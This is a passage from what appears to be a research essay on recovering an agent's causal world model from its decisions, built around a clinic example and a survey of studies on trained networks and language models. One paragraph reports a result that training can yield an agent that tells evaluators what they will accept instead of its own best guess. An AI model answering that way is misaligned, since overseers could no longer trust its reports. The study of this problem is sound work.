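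Suppose the designers of a treatment program meant the gain for patients with Y alone to be 0.3, but no such patients appeared in training. A program that learned a gain of 0.1 instead would still have made every training decision correctly. An observer who analysed it using 0.3 would get the impossible cycle.

Scoring the program's decisions in other wards would reveal the difference. If 79% of patients had only Y and the rest were healthy, the program would withhold treatment and lose about 0.15 per patient by the designers' figures. Theorem 2 requires low regret only under the utility function the observer uses. If an agent has low regret by that measure in every ward, its decisions are near-optimal for that utility and the theorem's guarantee holds, whatever the agent's own goal is.

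### Measuring the gains as well

An observer who doesn't know the utilities can sometimes recover them from the doctor's choices too. The derivation here mixes two interventions, as Richens and Everitt do, but it is not theirs, because they assume a known utility.

If an intervention fixes both diseases, the doctor's beliefs about how common they are, or which causes which, don't matter. Her expected gain from treating is just the gain for one type of patient. The observer can therefore mix healthy patients, as a proportion q of the ward, with patients of another type. Write b₀₀ for the gain from treating a healthy patient and b for the gain from treating one of the others. The doctor is indifferent when

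qb₀₀ + (1 − q)b = 0, so b = −b₀₀ × q/(1 − q).

| Patients mixed with healthy ones | Indifference point q | Gain, if treating a healthy patient loses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| both diseases | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Y alone | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| X alone | 1/3 | 0.5 |

The gains for healthy patients and the three other types are in the ratio −1 : 1.5 : 0.25 : 0.5. Multiplying by 0.4 would give the clinic's original figures, but the observer doesn't need to know the scale. Under do(X = 0), the indifference point of 0.706 gives A = 1.5 × (1 − 1/0.706) = −0.625, and

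P(Y=1) = (−0.625 + 1)/(0.25 + 1) = 0.3.

This takes three more indifference points than before. With N two-valued diseases it takes 2^N − 1 more, or 1,023 for ten diseases.

An imperfect doctor makes the measured gains uncertain. If her regret can be as high as 0.05, she might switch anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3 in the ward that mixes healthy patients with those who have Y alone. The observer would then estimate a relative gain between 0.11 and 0.43, when the true value is 0.25. The observer also has to know the regret bound in the same units, which here is an eighth of the loss from treating a healthy patient.

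The method fails if the observer can't set every variable that affects the gain. Suppose the observer can describe wards where everyone or nobody has X, but can't fix Y. Then the observer can't distinguish the two doctors from the start of this section, provided they agree about patients with X. One believes that X raises the rate of Y from 30% to 80%, and the other believes that it raises the rate from 75% to 80%. A single ward where every patient had Y alone would separate them, because only the first doctor would treat the patients there.

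### Ranking the interventions themselves

Halpern and Piermont derive a causal model and a utility function together from a richer kind of choice, in which the decision maker ranks interventions directly. These include conditional interventions such as "if the patient has both diseases, prevent X; otherwise do nothing".

As in the central bank example, an agent's indifference to adding a further intervention can reveal a causal belief without numerical utilities. The clinic's observer can't ask the doctor to rank interventions, and sees only whether the doctor treats in each ward.

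Halpern and Piermont prove that preferences can be represented by some causal model, probability and utility exactly when they satisfy five axioms. One of these, Recursivity, rules out a decision maker treating variables as affecting one another in a cycle. If a decision maker's own rankings revealed a cycle, no acyclic causal model could represent them. In the clinic, a cycle is weaker evidence about the doctor because the observer supplied the utilities and may have got them wrong.

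The causal model is unique only if the decision maker cares about every variable in the relevant circumstances. A health official who was indifferent to a rash would be equally willing to add or remove it after any intervention, so the rankings wouldn't show what the official thought caused it.

Even then, the uniqueness result covers only the causal equations, not the probabilities. Halpern and Piermont let utility depend on *exogenous* variables, which are outside factors that no intervention can change, such as whether a patient has a certain gene. An official who thinks half the patients have the gene and cares equally about every patient will rank interventions the same way as one who thinks a fifth have it but gives each of them four times the weight.

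Halpern and Piermont contrast their approach with Schenone's. Schenone follows Leonard Savage in assigning probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes, with states and outcomes kept separate. Richens and Everitt let them overlap, since the doctor's utility depends on the same diseases she is uncertain about. The clinic's observer can still separate the doctor's beliefs from her desires by setting both diseases directly.

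### Agents that may not be rational

The methods so far assume that the agent chooses what it considers best, or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They ask whether an observer who knows the environment and the person's behaviour perfectly can work out the reward function.

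An observer can't infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour without assuming something about how it plans, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If the agent is known to be optimal, watching it in enough different environments can reveal its reward function up to scale, much as the three extra measurements revealed the doctor's gains. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that more environments may not help when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

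Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A doctor, for example, might want nothing and follow a fixed habit, or be rewarded just for doing whatever she does. A program that already contains her behaviour needs only a few more lines to express either explanation. A third explanation, that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want but always chooses the worst way to get it, is about as simple as the ordinary one and predicts the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they reason that can't be learned from behaviour.

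In the clinic, the observer can still recover the causal model despite some of this ambiguity. If every gain is reversed and the doctor chooses the worst option, her decisions and the ratios between gains stay the same, so the observer recovers the same probabilities. Like the lookup table of sixteen numbers, a doctor who follows a fixed habit has an implicit causal world model if her habit produces the right decision in every ward.

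Consider also the reluctant doctor, who treats only when the expected gain is more than 0.05. An observer who used the clinic's true utilities estimated that 15% of patients without X have Y, instead of 30%. If the observer measures her gains from her own choices, they come out in the ratio −0.45 : 0.55 : 0.05 : 0.15, each 0.05 lower than before. She switches at 0.647 under do(X = 0), so A = 0.55 × (1 − 1/0.647) = −0.30 on this scale, and

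P(Y=1) = (−0.30 + 0.45)/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.3.

The observer can't tell whether she dislikes prescribing or is too cautious by her own standards, but gets the right probability in both cases because her reluctance counts against prescribing by the same amount in every ward. If she systematically misjudged small proportions, the measured gains would not correct for that error.

### A doctor who doubts the announcement

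Now suppose the doctor has accurate utilities and the correct causal model, but doesn't fully trust what she hears about a ward. She gives 20% weight to the possibility that nothing has changed. The expected gain in the unshifted clinic is 0.058, so in a ward where the true gain is g, she acts on

0.8g + 0.2 × 0.058.

This is positive whenever g is above −0.0145, so she treats in some wards where treatment does slightly more harm than good. Under do(X = 0), she switches at 0.723 instead of 0.706. An observer who assumed she believed the announcement would calculate that the rate of Y is 34% under do(X = 0) and 89% under do(X = 1). The observer would also calculate that the rate of X is 43% under do(Y = 0) and 45% under do(Y = 1), which suggests a weak arrow from Y to X that doesn't exist.

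Her regret never exceeds 0.0145, so Theorem 2 still applies. Richens and Everitt explicitly allow an agent to act on its own guess about the shift if its regret stays within the bound. With that bound, the intervals for the rate of X run from 0.40 to 0.46 and from 0.40 to 0.51. These overlap, so a cautious observer leaves out the false arrow.

A doctor with much stronger doubts about the shift, who gave more than about 81% weight to "nothing changed", would treat patients even in a ward where nobody had X. Above about 87%, she would treat patients in every ward, so the observer would learn nothing from her choices.

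Her decisions are identical to those of a trusting doctor who values treatment 0.0145 more for every patient. An observer who knows neither her utilities nor whether she trusts the announcement therefore can't tell whether she slightly doubts it or values treatment slightly more. An observer who knows her utilities can measure her doubt from the point where she switches. In a ward of healthy patients and patients with both diseases, for example, a trusting doctor with the same utilities switches at 0.6, while she switches at 0.6145. An observer who is sure that she trusts the announcement can measure her utilities instead.

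That observer can still recover the causal model, because a constant level of doubt shifts every gain by the same amount, just like the reluctant doctor's caution. The correction is only approximate if she trusts some announcements more than others. For example, she might believe that a hospital had prevented a disease but doubt that it had deliberately infected anyone. The last two rows show the results if she gives 20% weight to the possibility that supposedly infected patients were in fact left alone:

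| What the doctor doubts | Gains the observer uses | P(Y=1) under do(X=0) | P(Y=1) under do(X=1) | P(X=1) under do(Y=0) | P(X=1) under do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | true | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| every announcement | true | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| every announcement | measured | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| infections only | true | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| infections only | measured | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

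An observer with reliable information about the utilities may therefore still do better to measure the gains, because the measurements partly account for the agent's doubts about the shift. Comparing the measured gains with those calculated from the utilities also shows whether the agent has such doubts.

### The agent's model and the true one

Friedl and colleagues distinguish the true causal structure of an environment from the agent's *subjective* model of it. To make the two comparable, they assume that both contain the same variables and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes.

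An observer can use the same indifference points to study either model. The observer must assume that the doctor chooses well given her beliefs to learn what those beliefs are, but must know that her choices are good when judged by their actual results to learn about the diseases.

For example, the indifference points of the colleague who thinks that Y causes X reveal exactly what she believes. Her beliefs about the diseases are wrong, however, as her high regret in some mixed wards shows. Her regret could be low in every ward only if her model were close to the true one, at least for the variables that affect her task.

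High regret alone doesn't show that an agent has false beliefs, since a careless doctor with the correct model might lose as much as the colleague. Repeating each measurement with other references helps tell the two apart, because only the colleague's answers would stay consistent. Consistent answers can still come from a mixture of false beliefs, unusual goals and doubt about the shift, so the observer needs some independent evidence about at least one of these.

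Asking the agent what it believes could provide such evidence, but training an agent to answer honestly is difficult. Friedl and colleagues consider evaluators who reward the answers they judge correct. An agent that reports its own best guess may do no better than one that predicts what the evaluators will accept, even if the evaluators never make a mistake in training. The two agents give different answers only to questions that the evaluators would get wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favor any agent over equally capable ones, it may produce the one that imitates its evaluators. Their theorem covers questions about the values of variables, such as whether a patient has Y, and they leave questions about what causes what to later work.

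## Trying the method on trained systems

The doctors and robots in the examples so far were imaginary, and the agents in Richens and Everitt's simulation and in *General agents contain world models* had an explicit model by design. No published study seems to have run the full procedure on a trained agent, from choosing interventions to finding the agent's indifference points and building a causal graph from them. Levine's statement of the open problem covers only binary variables and a known utility, so even this simple case lacks a practical method. Several studies have done something close to part of the full procedure.

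### Reading a transition model from a network's values

Many reinforcement-learning agents choose actions by estimating *Q-values*. An action's Q-value in a given state is the total reward the agent expects after taking it, with later rewards usually counting for less. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recover a transition model from these estimates with a method they call P-learning.

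Suppose the factory robot values a cool machine tomorrow at 5 and a hot one at 2, counting all the rewards it expects from then on. Its Q-value for running the machine slow today is 4.4. If p is the chance that the machine will be hot tomorrow, then

2p + 5(1 − p) = 4.4,

so p = 0.2. This is the clinic's calculation again, except that the observer reads the average value from the network instead of inferring it from a switch.

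The observer needs more equations when there are more possible next states, and each extra goal supplies one. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite stochastic environment, having as many goals as states is almost always enough. In a deterministic environment, one goal is almost always enough, because only one next state has the right value.

Letcher and colleagues' agents needed fewer goals than the theory requires. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, they trained agents to move the fingertip to four positions. The Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies were nearly optimal at three new goals, including reaching a particular joint velocity, although the original agents' rewards had depended only on position.

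In a second environment, MountainCar, one agent trained on position goals and another on velocity goals. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics. The agents' goals therefore made little difference to the recovered models, but the shared error could come from the agents' training or from P-learning itself. Applying P-learning to exact Q-values from an environment with deliberately altered physics would help show which.

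P-learning is the closest existing work on trained agents, but the observer needs the Q-values and the rewards as well as the policy. Many agents, including most language models, don't produce Q-values. P-learning also recovers a transition model rather than a causal graph.

Trained agents may also fail to meet the theorem's main condition, low regret under shifts. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) compares three agents that did about equally well in their training environment. When the experimenters forced one variable, Z, to 0, the two standard agents lost a significant amount of reward, while the agent with an explicit causal model did as well as before.

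### A street map from taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues made the best-known attempt to recover a world model from a trained network's outputs in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

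All three networks almost always chose a legal next turn, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. The clinic's four single-disease shifts have the same weakness, since doctors with opposite causal beliefs make the same decisions under each of them.

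A harder test takes two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one must be legal after the other, so a network that knows where it is should accept the same continuations for both. Vafa and colleagues also forced the networks to take detours, replacing some of their turns with random legal ones:

| Network trained on | Score for matching continuations (maximum 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
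|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| shortest routes, altered distances | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

When the replacements were the legal turns that the network ranked lowest, the random-walk network's last figure fell to 51%.

Vafa and colleagues sampled this network's routes for 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations, then drew the map those routes implied. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required one. The resulting map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, the researchers randomly mislabelled turns in correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

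A street map is a transition model because it records where each move leads. The detours changed the taxi's position but not the streets, so they tested how the network recovers from unexpected moves, not how it adapts to a changed environment. A test closer to Richens and Everitt's would close a bridge, include the closure in the network's input, and check whether it chose a different route.

The study also tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

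### The map inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity that the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They could also predict which intersection a move would lead to, with 89% accuracy on held-out intersections.

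The network uses this information. Beckmann and colleagues edited its activity to encode a different intersection, one move from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position. This worked in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test.

The network makes mistakes mainly because it loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the correct intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can dominate. The routes used for the 2024 map made this more likely because their endpoints were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 for the training routes. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout a ride, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%.

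The other networks did worse in their analysis. In the one trained on shortest routes, they could identify only 13% of intersections to the same standard. The 2024 conclusion therefore looks right for that network but too strong for the one trained on random walks.

Richens and Everitt's theorem is consistent with both results, because it implies that agents that perform well have a model but doesn't apply to agents that perform badly. A map drawn from the random-walk network's routes reflects both the network's model of the streets and its errors about the taxi's position. To separate the two from behaviour alone, an observer could restate the taxi's position before each turn and see whether the illegal moves stopped.

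### One law or several

A network can also make excellent predictions without applying one consistent rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one formula, the force depended only on a single mass, through a cosine of a cosine. As a control, they repeated the exercise with a model that received the true masses, positions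 and velocities, and got the correct law every time.

They ran a related test on the board game Othello. They assigned random labels to boards, trained networks on a few examples, and checked how each network labelled the rest. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label. This happened 70% of the time with a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves, but also with one that had not been trained on any games. The networks with Othello training tended to give the same label to different boards that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar internal patterns. That network also has an accurate map, and the grouping makes its errors about its position less harmful.

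These tests retrain the network for each new task. They measure what it tends to learn from a little data, whereas Richens and Everitt's procedure uses the decisions of a fixed policy. But the orbit result suggests that a trained network may follow different rules in different wards. If it does, a causal graph that the procedure recovers from some wards may not predict the network's decisions in others.

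### Decision thresholds in language models

Language models take instructions in words, so an observer can easily put them in many hypothetical situations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could account for a model's answers to 16 questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

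Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. The decision questions came in equivalent versions. For example, a model might have to act if the probability exceeded one third, decide whether to act when missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to accept a bet at 2:1 odds. A model with a consistent belief should change its decision at the same probability in all three.

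For the most capable models, one number per case predicted the other answers well, putting pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were less predictable, and the form of the question affected their decisions more.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, so that one answer couldn't influence the other. The decisions contained some information about patients' true condition that the stated probabilities left out, though the gap was small for the strongest models. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) works in the opposite direction from Richens and Everitt. It treats a model's stated probabilities as its beliefs and infers its utilities from its choices.

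In these studies the observer recovers the agent's beliefs about single facts, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Finding a causal arrow would require comparing those beliefs across interventions, which the observer doesn't do.

### A protocol for a small test

The clinic's two diseases are enough for a first test of either a language model or a small trained policy. The design below combines Richens and Everitt's procedure with checks from the studies above.

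1. Fix the variables and the utility table. Give the diseases invented names, so that a language model can't rely on what it has read about real ones.
2. Give the agent something to learn from. Records from the unshifted clinic aren't enough, since they fit both directions of the arrow, so add records from a ward where everyone received the drug that prevents X. A trained policy can practise in a simulator instead.
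3. Score the agent's decisions in a random sample of mixed wards to estimate its regret.
4. For each of the four target interventions, find the indifference point by bisection. Ask about each mixture 101 times, in a new conversation each time, and take the majority answer.
5. Ask about eleven evenly spaced mixtures in each series as well. Bisection assumes that there is only one switch, so it can't reveal a second.
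6. Measure the gains from the agent's own choices in wards where both diseases are fixed, which takes three more indifference points.
7. Calculate the probabilities, with intervals, and draw an arrow only where the intervals don't overlap.
8. Use the recovered model to predict decisions under new shifts, and record the predictions before asking the agent.

This takes 9,393 queries for one wording of the questions, apart from those in steps 3 and 8.

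Each question has to be repeated because language models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose an agent follows the logit rule from the earlier example. In a ward where 65% of patients have had X prevented and the rest have both diseases, treating is slightly better, and the agent treats 62% of the time. A majority of 21 answers would be right about six times in seven, and a majority of 101 about 99% of the time. Closer to the switch, even a majority of 101 answers can be wrong, but the search still ends near the right value.

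The predictions in the last step should cover two kinds of shift. The first is a new mixture of wards the observer has already used. For example, if 65% of patients have had X prevented and the other 35% have been given Y, the expected gain from treating is −0.06 if X causes Y and 0.05 if Y causes X. But an agent with a table of stored gains could pass this test by averaging two of its entries.

The other kind is an intervention that wasn't used in the measurements, such as flipping X while preventing Y. Under the correct model, the doctor should then withhold treatment. If the agent's decision matches, the recovered graph has predicted behavior that the observer hadn't measured.

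### Control agents

Before testing a trained agent, the observer should run the same analysis on simple programs whose causal models are known:

| Control agent | P(Y=1) under do(X=0) | P(Y=1) under do(X=1) | P(X=1) under do(Y=0) | P(X=1) under do(Y=1) | Expected graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plans with the true model | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | X → Y |
| plans with the colleague's false model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.64 | Y → X |
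| always treats | no switch | no switch | no switch | no switch | none |

The planner with the false model is the most important control. If the analysis returned X → Y for this planner, the observer's own assumptions would be determining the answer. Its decisions are perfectly consistent, so the planner should pass every check except the one for regret.

A language model needs a second version of this control, in which the prompt states the colleague's probabilities and tells the model to use them. If the analysis works on the program but returns X → Y for the language model, the model is probably ignoring or misreading the instructions.

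Another useful control, adapted from the taxi study, is a program that plans with the true model but makes random mistakes as often as the trained agent does. If the program's estimates are much more accurate than the trained agent's, random mistakes can't fully explain the agent's errors.

### Shifts as words and shifts as inputs

An observer can describe a shift to a language model even if the model was never trained on a similar one. As with the doctor, the description must be believable and must not reveal the intervention's effects.

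The protocol supplies records instead of probabilities because current language models can probably work out the best decision if the prompt contains all the probabilities, and a test that stated them would mostly measure reading and arithmetic. The observer should also allow the same amount of reasoning in every query, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs about a case can change substantially while it reasons.

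A trained policy can receive the shift as numbers. For each group of patients in the ward, the input would give the group's proportion and a code for whether each disease is prevented, caused, flipped or left alone. This removes any ambiguity of wording, but the network has to learn the codes during training. To test it on flipping X while preventing Y, the experimenter would therefore have to train it on each change separately and leave out only the combination.

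The two versions also test different things. If a trained policy succeeds on the held-out combination, it has learned something general about the simulated clinic, and the experimenter knows exactly which wards it trained in. If a language model succeeds, it can build a causal model from records and use it, but the observer knows much less about how it learned to do this.

### Signs of failure

A probability slightly outside the range from 0 to 1 may mean only that the observer made too few queries. Under do(X = 1), for example, placing the switch at 0.39 instead of 0.435 gives P(Y=1) = 1.06. If the value is far outside the range, or stays outside it after more queries, the observer has probably misunderstood the task. The utilities may be wrong, the decision may affect the diseases, or the agent may be considering later rewards.

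Wrong utilities or doubts about the announcements can produce a cycle. If the cycle disappears when the observer uses the gains measured in step 6, one of these probably caused it. If it remains, the agent may be following different rules in different wards, like the orbit network with its five laws of gravity. The observer should then report the separate measurements rather than combine them into a graph.

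If an agent switches between two options more than once along one mixture, that is a more direct sign that no single causal model explains its decisions, because the expected gain from choosing one option over the other can cross zero only once. Yamin and colleagues give a version of this condition for agents that choose partly at random. As an outcome becomes more likely, the agent's choices must shift towards the options that are better in that outcome. In the clinic, the rate of treatment should never rise as the share of patients under do(X = 0) increases.

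Suppose an agent treats 70% of the time when that share is 0.3, 35% of the time at 0.5, and 65% at 0.7. With 101 answers at each share, the rise from 35% to 65% is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent may be misreading the percentages or reacting to particular numbers in the question. Asking about the same wards with patient counts instead of percentages would help show which.

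Answers that change with the wording suggest that the agent's decisions depend on how it interprets the description as well as on its causal beliefs. This may not be a serious problem in every model. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports only small changes when a small set of causal puzzles was rephrased. The observer should still run the whole protocol with several wordings. If the probabilities vary but the arrow always points the same way, the observer can trust the graph more than the probabilities. If the arrow reverses, the observer has not recovered a causal model that the agent holds regardless of how the question is worded.
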